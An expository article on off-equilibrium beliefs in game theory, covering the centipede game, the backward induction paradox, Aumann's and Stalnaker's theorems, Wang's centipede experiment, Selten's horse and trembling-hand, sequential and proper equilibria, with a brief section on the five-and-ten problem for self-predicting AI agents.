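# Off-equilibrium reasoning in game theory and AI agents' beliefs about actions they will not take

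## Why players need beliefs about moves that will not be made

In game theory, off-equilibrium reasoning is reasoning about what players would believe and do after a move that the theory predicts nobody will make. Many predictions depend on it. For example, a firm might stay out of a market because the firm already there would start a price war. The price war never happens, but a theorist who wants to defend the prediction has to explain why the existing firm would start one if the other firm entered. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) therefore proposed a new standard for solving games with several moves, which requires specifying each player's beliefs at every point where that player might have to choose, including points that play will never reach.

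This difficulty also arises outside games. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker observed in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) that deliberation of any kind requires reasoning about situations that the agent knows will never come about. An artificial agent that can predict its own choice has to reason about options it already knows it will reject, and it is surprisingly hard to say how it should do this.

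### Trees, strategies and beliefs

A game tree is a diagram of a game in which players move in turn. Each branching point, or node, belongs to one player, and the branches leaving it are that player's possible moves. Every path ends with a payoff for each player, a number that measures how much the player values that outcome. Sometimes a player cannot tell which of several nodes play has reached. Those nodes then form an information set, and the player must choose in the same way at all of them. In the simplest games everyone sees every earlier move, so each information set contains a single node.

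A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a move at every node where the player might have to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) stresses that this includes nodes the plan itself rules out. A player who is unsure what the others will do can compare strategies by their expected utility, which is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by the probability the player gives it. When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule prescribes the new probabilities. The probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of the evidence.

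The best-known solution to a game is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Backward induction is a more demanding procedure for games with a last move. It solves the game from the last move to the first, assuming that players make the best choice at every decision point, or node. Its usual justification is common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Any solution divides the nodes of the game tree into those that play will reach if everyone moves as predicted and those it will not, which are called off-path nodes.

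### Ann, Bob and a game that ends at once

A short version of the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, shows why off-path nodes matter. Ann and Bob alternate moves, up to three in total. On each move, a player can take, which ends the game, or pass. Ann's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Node | Player | Result of taking | Result of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
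| 1 | Ann | (1, 0) | Bob moves |
| 2 | Bob | (0, 2) | Ann moves again |
| 3 | Ann | (3, 1) | (2, 4) |

Backward induction starts at node 3. If play got that far, Ann would get 3 by taking and 2 by passing, so she would take. Bob can work this out, so at node 2 he compares the 2 he gets by taking with the 1 he would get once Ann took after him, and he takes. Ann can work that out too, so at node 1 she compares the 1 she gets by taking with the 0 she would get by passing, and she takes. The game ends after one move with payoffs of (1, 0), although both players would have preferred either outcome at node 3.

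The argument needs only a few layers of knowledge. Bob has to know that Ann is rational, and Ann has to know that Bob is rational and that he knows this about her. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) proved more generally that the first player ends the game immediately if, at the start, the players have common knowledge that everyone will choose rationally at the nodes play actually reaches. Game theorists have long disputed what players should think at the other nodes.

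Nodes 2 and 3 are now off-path, and Ann's decision depends on both. Let *q* be the probability she assigns to Bob passing at node 2. If he takes, she gets 0. If he passes, she takes at node 3 and gets 3. Passing at node 1 is therefore worth 3*q* to her and taking is worth 1, so she should pass whenever *q* is greater than 1/3.

Bob's choice similarly depends on what he expects Ann to do at node 3. Let *r* be the probability he assigns to Ann passing again after he has seen her pass once. Passing is then worth 1 × (1 − *r*) + 4*r*, or 1 + 3*r*, to him, and taking is worth 2, so he should pass whenever *r* is greater than 1/3. The prediction that Ann ends the game at once thus depends on her estimate of *r*, a belief that Bob would hold only in a situation that, according to the prediction, never arises. A value above 1/3 would not be far-fetched, because Bob would form this belief just after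 seeing Ann make a move that the prediction rules out.

This also explains why a strategy has to cover nodes that it rules out. Ann has four strategies. The two that begin with taking differ only in what she would do at node 3, which she never reaches under either, so they are the same plan of action. Osborne's survey *Strategic and extensive games* (2005) suggests reading the unused part of such a strategy as a belief of the other player. What Ann's strategy specifies for node 3 is then what Bob expects her to do there, and also what Ann thinks Bob expects. On this reading, a solution to the game includes the players' beliefs about moves nobody will make as well as the moves themselves.

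Nash equilibrium alone barely constrains these beliefs, as another of Osborne's examples shows. One player goes left or right, and a second player sees the move and responds. After left, the second player can choose payoffs of (2, 1) or (0, 0). After right, the options are (1, 2) or (0, 0). In one Nash equilibrium, the first player goes right because the second player's strategy answers left with (0, 0). Carrying out that threat would reduce the second player's payoff from 1 to 0, but the second player never has to, because the first player goes right. Backward induction rules out the threat, because a second player who actually faced left would choose (2, 1), so the first player should go left. Osborne adds that experience would not necessarily expose the error, since a first player who always goes right never finds out how the second would have answered left.

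### Where ordinary probability gives out

Backward induction settles what Bob should expect at node 3 by fiat, since it assumes a best choice at every node no matter how play got there. A theorist who would rather derive his expectation from his earlier beliefs will naturally turn to Bayes' rule:

*r* = P(Ann passes at node 1 and would pass at node 3) / P(Ann passes at node 1)

If Bob accepted the solution before the game began, he was certain that Ann would take. The numerator and denominator are then both zero, so the ratio is undefined. Bob's earlier beliefs are therefore compatible with every value of *r* from 0 to 1, including those above 1/3, which would overturn the prediction he started from.

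Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, gives an example in which this freedom decides the outcome. A firm is considering whether to enter a market where an incumbent already sells. The entrant is equally likely to be weak or strong, and the incumbent cannot tell which it is. If the firm enters, the incumbent can collude, for a payoff of 50, or fight, for a payoff of 60 against a weak entrant and 0 against a strong one. Suppose everyone expects both kinds of entrant to stay out. Entry then has probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not restrict what the incumbent would believe about the entrant's strength if it saw the firm enter. Unlike Bob's missing belief, which was about a future move, this one is about a fact that is already settled.

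If the incumbent believes that a firm that enters is strong with probability 0.1, fighting is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54, more than the 50 from colluding. The incumbent would fight, so both kinds of entrant stay out and nothing happens to contradict the belief. If the incumbent instead keeps the original probability of 0.5, fighting is worth only 30, so the incumbent would collude and both kinds of entrant come in. The incumbent switches from fighting to colluding when the probability rises above 1/6. Rasmusen finds the belief behind the stay-out equilibrium implausible because it implies that weak firms enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones. However, the belief breaks no rule of probability, so excluding it requires some further principle.

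*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) shows that asking directly which action Bob would prefer does not remove the need for conditional probabilities. Standard expected utility theory determines what someone prefers given an event by comparing two acts that have the same results whenever the event does not occur. If the event has probability zero, the difference between the acts carries a weight of zero, so the person is indifferent between any two such acts. Before the game, Bob is sure that Ann will take and leave him with 0, so his plans to take and to pass at node 2 both have an expected utility of 0. A plan to do something there that left him far worse off would have the same expected utility. Backward induction requires a best choice at every node given the player's beliefs at that node, so it needs the conditional probabilities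 that the standard theory does not supply.

Blume and colleagues reject the obvious repair, forbidding zero probabilities, as too restrictive. The resulting theory could not describe an equilibrium in which each player settles on a definite move and the others count on it. The theorist also cannot list the unlikely moves before solving the game, because which moves are unlikely depends on the equilibrium being considered.

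Game theorists generally make the missing beliefs part of the solution instead. In the basic form, which Osborne describes, a solution consists of a strategy for each player and a probability distribution over the nodes in each information set. The beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, and each player's strategy must be optimal given the beliefs. The weakest version of the Bayes' rule requirement allows any beliefs at information sets that play does not reach, so it permits Rasmusen's implausible equilibrium as well as the plausible one. Much of the later theory consists of attempts to specify more precisely what a surprised player should believe.

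### When the rejected move is one's own

Ann also has beliefs about her own moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players in standard models of games who have made their decisions are certain of their own strategies, and no further information could change that. So once Ann has decided to take, she assigns probability zero to her passing, just as Bob does.

Game theorists seldom worry about how to evaluate moves that will not be made, because the game tree already lists the payoffs for every move. To check whether Ann has chosen well, they replace her strategy with another, keep her beliefs about Bob fixed, and see what she would get. An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world has no such list. It must infer what each action would lead to from its beliefs about the world, which include a prediction of what it will do.

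*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of embedded agents, uses the five-and-ten problem to illustrate why it is hard for an agent to reason about actions it will not take. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten. But if it knows its own behavior, it may be certain that it will not take the ten, and then it is unclear how it should work out what would happen if it did. It may conclude that taking the ten would leave it worse off, and take the five for that reason. In one version, the agent reaches this conclusion by proving it as a theorem.

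Discussions of the problem often involve two theories of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. An EDT agent that is certain it will take the five has the same difficulty as Bob, because the value of the ten is conditional on an event of probability zero. A CDT agent does not have to condition on its own action, but it still needs sensible beliefs about what the actions it will not take would cause.

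Events of probability zero raise two questions here, and an answer to one need not answer the other. Bob has to decide what to believe about another player after a surprise. If Ann passes, he sees her do it and must give up something he believed, perhaps that she is rational or that she understands the game. The agent with the two bills has to decide what to believe about an option it rejects itself. Because it leaves the ten where it is, no observation forces it to reconsider.

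Ann faces both questions at node 1. To evaluate passing, she has to suppose something about herself that she is sure is false, and then work out what Bob would conclude from it.

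## Whether belief in rationality survives a surprising move

Backward induction assumes that if Ann passes at node 1, Bob is still certain at node 2 that she is rational and will therefore take at node 3. But the same argument concludes that a rational Ann never passes at node 1, so Bob is supposed to keep relying on her rationality just after seeing evidence against it. Game theorists call this the backward induction paradox.

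Doubts of this kind go back to Rosenthal's 1981 paper. Ken Binmore, Cristina Bicchieri, Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden, and Philip Reny developed them over the following decade or so. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, say the flaw is the claim that Bob knows Ann is rational when his turn comes, which is legitimate only if nothing has given him a reason to doubt her rationality. Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, says that rational players would not necessarily follow their backward induction strategies after a deviation, and believes that most of the field now accepts this.

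### What Bob could conclude from a pass

*Epistemic Game Theory* (Pacuit and Roy, 2012) describes two ways Bob could explain Ann's pass in a game like this one. Ann may be rational and have passed because she expects him to pass. In that case she will take at node 3, so *r*, the probability that she passes again, is zero and Bob should take. Or her pass may have been a mistake, and a player who makes one mistake may make another. Suppose Bob thinks Ann would pass again half the time if her pass was a mistake, and he gives that explanation probability *m*. Then *r* is *m*/2. Bob should pass when *r* is above 1/3, so he should pass when *m* is above 2/3.

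Common knowledge of rationality fails under both explanations. If Ann made a mistake, she was not rational. If she expects Bob to pass, she must doubt either that he is rational or that he is confident she would take at node 3.

Ann may try to exploit this. *The Power of Paradox* (Brandenburger, 2001) describes a bluff in a centipede game with slightly different payoffs, and the same reasoning applies here. Ann believes that Bob thinks she is equally likely to take or pass at node 3. Passing would then be worth 2.5 to him on average, so she expects him to pass, and she passes, intending to take at node 3. But Bob expects this plan, so he takes and Ann gets 0. Both have chosen rationally given their beliefs, and each believes that the other is rational. Belief in rationality fails only at the next level, because Ann believes that Bob doubts her rationality.

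Ann can rationally pass even when there is full common belief in rationality at the start of the game. The paradox therefore can't be explained just by saying that full common belief leads to backward induction and real players fall a little short of it. *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games* (Wang, 2015) includes such a case, retold here with Ann and Bob. Before the first move, Bob is certain that Ann will take, because he is certain that she expects him to take. If she passes anyway, he concludes that she would pass again, so he passes too. Ann correctly foresees this, so she passes, Bob passes, and she takes at node 3 for a payoff of 3.

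Before the first move, Ann and Bob are each certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on at every level. But Bob is wrong about what Ann expects, and therefore about what she will do. After her first move, he stops believing that she is rational, and she benefits from this change in his belief.

Elchanan Ben-Porath worked out which strategies are possible when, at the start of the game, players are certain of each other's rationality, certain of each other's certainty, and so on. Dekel and Gul report his result for games of perfect information without ties. The possible strategies are those that remain after first deleting every strategy for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better, and then repeatedly deleting only strategies for which some alternative is better whatever the others do. In Ann and Bob's game, the first step removes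 Ann's plan to pass twice. Bob's plan to pass is now worse than taking if Ann passes, but equally good if she takes at once, so it stays. Ann's plan to pass and then take also stays, because it is her best reply to Bob passing. Backward induction would require deleting Bob's plan to pass, which certainty at the start can't justify.

### Requiring the belief to last

A defender of backward induction could require common belief in rationality at the later nodes too. Reny (1993), in *Common Belief and the Theory of Games with Perfect Information*, studied two-player games in which both players see every earlier move. He showed that, outside a small class of these games, rationality cannot be common belief at every node that a rational player could have allowed play to reach.

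In the centipede game, rationality cannot still be common belief at node 2, even though rational play could reach that node. Passing at node 1 is Ann's best move if she thinks Bob is likely enough to pass. Suppose that she has passed and that rationality is still common belief. Bob then believes that Ann will take at node 3, so he takes. Ann believes that he is rational and expects this of her, so she expects him to take. She learned nothing about Bob by making her own move, so she must have expected this when she passed. She therefore gave up a payoff of 1 for a payoff of 0, which was irrational and contradicts the supposition.

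Reny's condition applies only to nodes that rational play could reach, and this restriction matters. If taking at node 1 gave Ann 4 instead of 1, passing would be irrational whatever she believed about Bob, because she could get at most 3 by passing. Nobody would then expect Bob to keep believing in her rationality after a pass, and the condition would not require him to.

*Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (Reny, 1995) concludes that a player can rationally deviate from the backward induction solution when rationality is not common belief throughout the game, even if it was common belief at the beginning.

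Kaushik Basu reached a related impossibility by listing what a theory of rational play should satisfy. Dekel and Gul give four requirements:

1. Rational players choose the best action at every node.
2. They start out certain that the others are rational, and remain so until they see an action that no rational strategy includes.
3. After seeing such an action, they can no longer rule out anything that player might do.
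4. If an action could bring a player at least as much as some payoff that is possible under the theory, the theory must allow it.

Suppose a theory requires Ann to take at node 1. If she passes, Bob has seen an irrational action, and by the third requirement he may think she will pass again. He might then pass too, which could bring Ann 3 instead of 1, so the fourth requirement forces the theory to allow her to pass at node 1. But if the theory allows this, her pass gives Bob no reason to doubt that she is rational. He expects her to take at node 3, so he takes at node 2. Passing therefore brings Ann 0 and is not rational, so no theory meets all four requirements.

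The fourth is the most questionable. Dekel and Gul point out that common certainty at the start allows Bob to be sure Ann will not pass, even though passing is consistent with everyone being rational, and that the fourth implicitly excludes this possibility. The case in which Ann profits from Bob's surprise is an example of it.

### Two theorems with opposite conclusions

Halpern (2003), in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, recalls a round table at a 1998 conference on whether common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction. Robert Aumann presented a theorem that, in games where everyone sees every earlier move, players with common knowledge of "substantive rationality" will follow backward induction. Stalnaker answered with a theorem that they need not. The two men seemed to be using the same definitions, and both proofs were correct.

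Aumann published his theorem in 1995. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out its model formally. The model has a set of possible states of the world, each of which specifies a complete strategy for every player. Each player has a partition, which divides the states into groups. The player can tell which group contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that group apart. Players know their own strategies, so a player's strategy is the same in every state of a group. A player knows a claim if it is true in every state of the group that contains the true state.

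A player is rational at a node if no other strategy would do better, from that node on, in every state the player considers possible. A player is substantively rational if they would be rational at every node where they might have to move, were play to reach that node. Aumann's theorem assumes that no player gets the same payoff from two different endings of the game.

In Ann and Bob's centipede, the proof follows the steps of backward induction, and common knowledge of rationality justifies each one. The proof does not involve what Bob would think after seeing Ann pass. Aumann judges Bob's choice at node 2 by what Bob knows in the actual state, where he may know that play will not reach that node.

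Halpern traced the disagreement between Aumann and Stalnaker to how they read the phrase "if play were to reach the node, the player would be rational there". Aumann holds the player's actual knowledge fixed and asks whether the strategy is good from that node on. Stalnaker asks what the player would know or believe if play had reached the node, which the theorist has to answer by looking at a different state, one where play does reach it.

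Halpern represented this step with a selection function. For a state *w* and a node *v*, the function *f*(*w*, *v*) picks out the state closest to *w* in which play reaches *v*. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- **F1.** Play reaches *v* in the selected state.
- **F2.** If play already reaches *v* in *w*, the selected state is *w* itself.
- **F3.** The strategies in the selected state are the same as those in *w* from *v* onward.

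Pacuit and Roy work through an example in which Ann and Bob always receive equal payoffs. Each can stop the game or continue it.

| Node | Player | Result of stopping | Result of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | (2, 2) | Bob moves |
| 2 | Bob | (1, 1) | Ann moves again |
| 3 | Ann | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |

By backward induction, both players always continue and each gets 3. Four of the model's five states matter here. Ann always knows which state is true.

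| State | Ann at node 1 | Bob at node 2 | Ann at node 3 | States Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*1 | stop | stop | continue | *w*1 |
| *w*2 | continue | stop | continue | *w*2, *w*3 |
| *w*3 | continue | stop | stop | *w*2, *w*3 |
| *w*4 | continue | continue | continue | *w*4 |

If the true state is *w*1, Ann stops at once and both players get 2. Both know that the state is *w*1, so everything true in it is common knowledge, including that Ann would continue at node 3.

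On Aumann's reading, Bob is irrational at node 2. He knows that Ann would continue after him, so he would get 3 by continuing, yet his strategy is to stop and get 1. Rationality is therefore not common knowledge in *w*1, and the example does not contradict Aumann's theorem.

On Stalnaker's reading, the theorist must evaluate Bob's choice in the closest state in which play reaches node 2, which is *w*2. There Bob cannot tell whether he is in *w*2, where Ann would continue at node 3, or in *w*3, where she would stop and leave him with 0. Since continuing might bring him 0, he does not know that it beats stopping for 1, so stopping is rational. Ann's choices are also rational. At node 1 she knows that Bob would stop and leave her with 1, so she does better to stop for 2. For node 3 the closest state is *w*4, where she continues and gets 3. In *w*1 it is therefore common knowledge that everyone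 is substantively rational, yet the outcome is not the backward induction one.

The two readings differ in whether Bob may change his mind about Ann. He actually knows that she would continue at node 3. But if she surprised him by continuing at node 1, he would consider it possible that she would stop at node 3. Halpern's fourth condition forbids this change:

- **F4.** Whatever play from *v* onward a player considers possible in the selected state, the player already considered possible in *w*.

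The example violates F4, because in *w*2 Bob considers it possible that Ann would stop at node 3, but in *w*1 he does not. Halpern proved that if the selection function satisfies all four conditions, common knowledge of substantive rationality again implies backward induction. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which players' views about later play never change.

Ann and Bob's centipede could not have served as the example, because Ann cannot pass in it if rationality, on Stalnaker's reading, is common knowledge. Suppose she did pass in some state. Ann knows her own strategy, so she passes in every state she considers possible, and play reaches node 2 in all of them. By F2, the closest state in which node 2 is reached is then the state itself, so Bob has nothing to revise. He knows that Ann would take at node 3, so he takes at node 2. Ann knows that he will, so passing is irrational,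 which contradicts the assumption that she is rational. The players can pass in the earlier case because Bob began with a false belief about Ann, whereas anything he knows must be true.

*Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* objects that in partition models everything a player is certain of has to be true, so no player ever has a belief that could need revising. Stalnaker's own models let players be certain of something false, and they add a ranking of the possibilities that a player has excluded. Bob might be certain that Ann will take at once, and rank "she passes and then takes" above "she passes twice". If Ann passed, he would adopt the first belief and take. With the opposite ranking he would pass. Before the game, these two versions of Bob have the same beliefs about what will happen and differ only in their rankings.

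### What a move causes and what it is evidence for

Stalnaker connects the dispute to a distinction between causal and evidential reasoning. "If Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, someone else would have" is a causal claim about what would have happened had he not written the play, and is almost certainly false. "If Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, someone else did" is an evidential claim about what to conclude on learning that scholars have the wrong author, and is true because somebody wrote the play.

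Ann's pass gives Bob a turn, but it need not change what she would do at node 3. Condition F3 expresses this causal independence by keeping everyone's strategy fixed from the node onward. Her pass may still be evidence about what she would do at node 3, because the same confusion or the same plan could lie behind both moves. F4 excludes that evidence. It confuses causes with evidence to infer that, because her pass would not change what she does later, it should not change what Bob expects her to do later.

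Stalnaker finds a similar confusion in games with more than two players. The players choose independently, so one player's choice cannot influence another's, but learning about one choice can still give a third player evidence about the other. If two players had the same teacher, for example, an odd move by one is a reason to expect an odd move from the other.

One can still defend backward induction by arguing that Ann's pass is only weak evidence against her rationality. Dekel and Gul observe that in Aumann's model and others that support backward induction, earlier deviations don't affect what players expect later. One way to justify this is to treat a surprising move as a tremble, a slip that is unlikely to happen again. In another approach, which game theorists call strong belief, Bob keeps believing that Ann is rational as long as some rational plan fits what she has done, so he supposes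 that she passed in order to take at node 3. Asheim (1999), in *On the Epistemic Foundation for Backward Induction*, obtains backward induction by having each player believe in the opponent's rationality separately in each subgame, the part of the game that starts at a given node, as well as in the game as a whole.

de Bruin (2008), in *Common Knowledge of Rationality in Extensive Games*, criticises both camps. Aumann's defence treats playing the game as a single event, which de Bruin considers incompatible with the principle of rationality that Aumann applies at each node. Reny treats the game as extended in time, as the paradox requires, but according to de Bruin he relies on implausible policies for revising beliefs. The second charge is the weaker one as far as the impossibility result goes. In the centipede, at least, the contradiction at node 2 arises however Bob revises his beliefs,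 provided that he is supposed to keep the one about rationality. De Bruin's complaint has more force against the further claim that passing is rational, since that does depend on Bob revising in Ann's favour.

Writers on the paradox also disagree about whether the difficulty arises only in games. Brandenburger thinks it could not arise with a single player, because Bob's neglect of a zero-probability event is untenable only if another person can bring the event about. Stalnaker attributes the contrast between games and individual decisions to how theorists happen to have formulated the two subjects.

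A puzzle that Dekel and Gul take from Giacomo Bonanno supports Stalnaker's view. It involves only one agent, who can choose *a*, which pays $100, or *b*, which pays nothing. Suppose it is an axiom that the agent is rational. It follows that the agent does not choose *b*. In elementary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so "if the agent chooses *b*, it gets at least $1,000" is true. A rational agent would then have to reject *a* too, which is a contradiction. Dekel and Gul identify the same problem here as in the centipede game, which is that an assumption about how the agent behaves is kept while considering what would happen if the agent behaved otherwise.

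### Asking second movers what they believe

People usually pass at least once in laboratory centipede games, but their moves alone reveal little about their beliefs. *Common p-belief in rationality in centipede games* (García Galocha, 2020) shows that almost any behaviour is consistent with players being rational and having almost common belief in rationality, meaning that they assign it a high probability instead of being certain.

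Wang therefore asked players directly, in a 2013 experiment with 120 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each of the ten sessions had 12 participants, who played 15 rounds of a three-move centipede game with changing partners but kept the same role, first or second mover, throughout. Half the sessions used a standard version, in which the players' combined payoff grew if they passed, and the other half used a version in which it was always 50. Participants played 450 games of each version.

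In the standard version, taking at node 1 paid the first mover 20 and the second mover 10. Taking at node 2 paid them 10 and 40, and taking at node 3 paid them 40 and 30. If both players passed throughout, they got 25 and 45. As in Ann and Bob's game, the first mover should pass if the chance of the second mover passing is above 1/3. The second mover should pass only if the chance of the first mover passing at node 3 is above 2/3. Wang chose the payoffs in the constant-sum version to keep both thresholds unchanged.

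Players committed to a full strategy in advance. First movers then predicted whether the second mover had chosen to take or pass. Second movers assigned a percentage chance to each combination of a first mover's strategy and prediction. If the first mover had passed at node 1, the second mover learned this and gave new percentages. Accurate forecasts earned extra money.

Wang counted a second mover as still believing in the first mover's rationality after a pass only if the new forecast gave a 100% chance that the first mover both planned to take at node 3 and expected the second mover to pass. This was rare in both versions and rarer in the constant-sum version (*p* = 0.0906), a difference that Wang calls significant in one part of the paper and not significant in another. Before play began, however, belief in the first mover's rationality tended to be more common in the constant-sum version,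 where it moved toward 100% over the rounds. Experience apparently strengthened the initial belief but did not make it robust to a surprising move.

Two features of the design probably make belief in rationality look more fragile than it was. A second mover who was 95% sure that the first mover was rational counted as not believing it. Also, first movers predicted only whether the second mover would take or pass, not how likely each was. A first mover who thought the second mover had a 40% chance of passing would be right to pass, because passing is worthwhile when that chance is above 1/3, but would also be right to predict that the second mover would take. Wang's measure classifies that combination as irrational, so a second mover who correctly suspected it would appear to have stopped believing that the first mover was rational.

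The experiment also suggests why a rational first mover might pass. Wang proposes that some players care about the combined payoff as well as their own. In the standard version, passing can be the best choice for such a first mover whatever the second mover does, but the constant-sum version gives no such reason to pass. First movers more often chose to pass and then take in the standard version (*p* = 0.0577), and second movers also passed more often (*p* = 0.0367). A second mover who sees a pass can therefore keep believing that the first mover is rational and give up the belief that the first mover cares only about their own payoff.

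## Trembles: treating every surprise as a small mistake

One way to give Bob a belief after Ann passes is to suppose that she meant to take and slipped. Game theorists call such a mistake a tremble. If every move has some small probability of happening by mistake, play can reach every node, and Bayes' rule gives the players beliefs at all of them. The theorist then shrinks these probabilities toward zero and keeps the choices and beliefs that this process approaches.

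Selten (1975) introduced the method in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. Ten years earlier he had proposed subgame perfection, which extends backward induction by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. But a subgame can't cut through an information set, so in some games the only subgame is the whole game, and the requirement adds nothing to Nash equilibrium. Selten's later definition has three steps:

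1. Give every action at every information set a small minimum probability.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of this perturbed game. Players give any action that is not a best reply only its minimum probability.
3. Repeat with smaller and smaller minimum probabilities, which tend to zero.

A combination of strategies is a perfect equilibrium if equilibria of the perturbed games approach it as the trembles shrink to zero. This needs to hold for only one sequence of trembles. Selten proved that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one perfect equilibrium.

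### Selten's horse

Selten illustrated the definition with a three-player game known as Selten's horse. Player 1 goes down or across. If player 1 goes across, player 2 also chooses between down and across. If either goes down, player 3 moves without knowing which of them did.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | does not move | left | (3, 2, 2) |
| down | does not move | right | (0, 0, 0) |
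| across | down | left | (4, 4, 0) |
| across | down | right | (0, 0, 1) |
| across | across | does not move | (1, 1, 1) |

The game has two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In the "down" equilibrium, player 1 goes down and player 3 goes left. Player 2 never moves, but must plan to go across at least a third of the time, or player 1 would expect more than 3 from going across. In the "across" equilibrium, players 1 and 2 both go across. Player 3 never moves, but must plan to go right at least three quarters of the time, or player 2 would do better by going down.

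Trembles rule out the down equilibrium. Suppose player 1 occasionally goes across by mistake, so player 2 sometimes has to move. Player 3 almost always goes left, so player 2 gets almost 4 by going down and only 1 by going across. Player 2 therefore goes down as often as the perturbed game allows. But then player 1 can get almost 4 by going across, more than the 3 from going down. This happens however small the trembles are, so no equilibrium of the perturbed games comes close to the down equilibrium.

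The across equilibrium survives only if player 3, on having to move, assigns a low enough probability π to player 1 having gone down. According to the University of Helsinki's *Extensive game with imperfect information* (2015), going left is then worth 2π to player 3 and going right 1 − π. Going right is best if π is below 1/3, and player 3 is indifferent if π is 1/3.

Sadanand and Tsakas (2023), in *Selten's Horse*, object that rejecting the down equilibrium demands too much rationality of player 2. They argue that player 2's plan to go across is not really an empty threat, since the payoffs it prevents, (4, 4, 0), could not occur in any equilibrium. This may explain why player 1 shouldn't count on getting 4, but it doesn't explain why player 2, if given the move and still expecting player 3 to go left, would accept 1 instead of 4.

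Laboratory results give some support to each side. Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025), in *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response*, had 162 people play for 50 periods with changing partners. In each period, participants chose how often to make each move in 100 automated plays. About 37% of plays ended in the outcome of the down equilibrium, and about 17% in that of the across equilibrium. In longer sessions where the same three people stayed together, the figures were 73% and 10%. But player 2's most common strategy across the experiments was to go down every time, as Selten's argument predicts. Players 1 and 3 couldn't see player 2's strategy when player 1 went down, so they had little reason to react to it. The down equilibrium may also appeal to players partly because it pays all three of them more than the across equilibrium does.

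### Beliefs as limits

Selten's definition gives player 3 a belief only indirectly, through the trembles. Kreps and Wilson made the beliefs explicit. Beliefs are consistent with the players' strategies if the two together are the limit of a sequence of strategies and beliefs in which every action has positive probability and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. A sequential equilibrium combines consistent beliefs with strategies that are optimal at every information set given those beliefs.

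For the across equilibrium, let *a* be the probability that player 1 goes down by mistake and *b* the probability that player 2 does so if given the move. Bayes' rule then gives

π = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*b*)

The result depends on how fast *a* and *b* shrink relative to each other, as two sequences show:

| *a* | *b* | π when *n* = 100 | Limit of π | Player 3's best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
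| 1/*n* | 1/*n* | 0.503 | 1/2 | left |
| 1/*n*² | 1/*n* | 0.010 | 0 | right |

In both sequences the trembles disappear and the players' strategies approach the same limit, but player 3 ends up with different beliefs, which make different moves optimal. Other sequences produce all the remaining values of π between 0 and 1, so consistency does not restrict player 3's belief here. Going right is part of a sequential equilibrium because some sequences bring π to 1/3 or less.

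Even when the minimum probabilities are equal for both players, the perturbed game has an equilibrium close to an across equilibrium. Player 2 chooses to go down slightly more often than the minimum requires, about twice as often as player 1, which brings π to 1/3. Player 3 is then indifferent and goes right three quarters of the time, which makes player 2 indifferent between going down and going across.

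The same freedom allows the implausible stay-out equilibrium in the market-entry example. Weak firms can remain nine times as likely as strong ones to enter by mistake, however rare mistakes become, so the incumbent's belief is consistent.

Milchtaich (2023), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, gives a simpler example of the problem. Player 1 can stay out or choose *L* or *R*. If player 1 does not stay out, player 2 has to guess which was chosen, and gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Player 1 gets 2 if player 2 guesses *L* and 0 if player 2 guesses *R*, whether or not the guess is correct. If player 1 gets 1 for staying out, that is the right choice only when player 2 would guess *R*. A sequential equilibrium can include that guess, because player 2 may believe that player 1 trembles to *R* much more often than to *L*. But the opposite belief is just as reasonable, and it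 would make player 1 choose *L* or *R* instead of staying out. Milchtaich objects that theorists require a justification for the players' strategies but choose off-path beliefs largely as they please.

Milchtaich's alternative accepts an equilibrium only if its strategies are optimal under every consistent belief. This removes the arbitrary choice but leaves some games without an equilibrium. Selten's horse is one, because going right is not optimal for player 3 when π is above 1/3, and the down equilibrium fails at player 2's node.

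Consistent beliefs can also be hard to interpret. Although they are limits of sensible beliefs, they need not fit any single hypothesis about the strategies the other players had been using. Kreps and Wilson thought that they always would, but Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed otherwise in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*.

Selten's definition and Kreps and Wilson's usually give the same predictions. Every perfect equilibrium is also sequential, and *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium* recounts Kreps and Wilson's finding that for almost all payoffs, almost all sequential equilibria are perfect. The main difference is that Selten requires players to choose optimally while the trembles are still present, whereas Kreps and Wilson require this only in the limit.

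### Making costly mistakes rarer

If relative tremble rates matter so much, a theory should constrain them. In 1978, Roger Myerson proposed that players make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones. In his definition, if one of a player's strategies has a lower expected payoff than another, given what the others are doing, the player may choose the worse one with at most ε times the probability of the better one, where ε is a small positive number. A proper equilibrium is a limit, as ε tends to zero, of mixed-strategy profiles that meet this condition and give every strategy positive probability.

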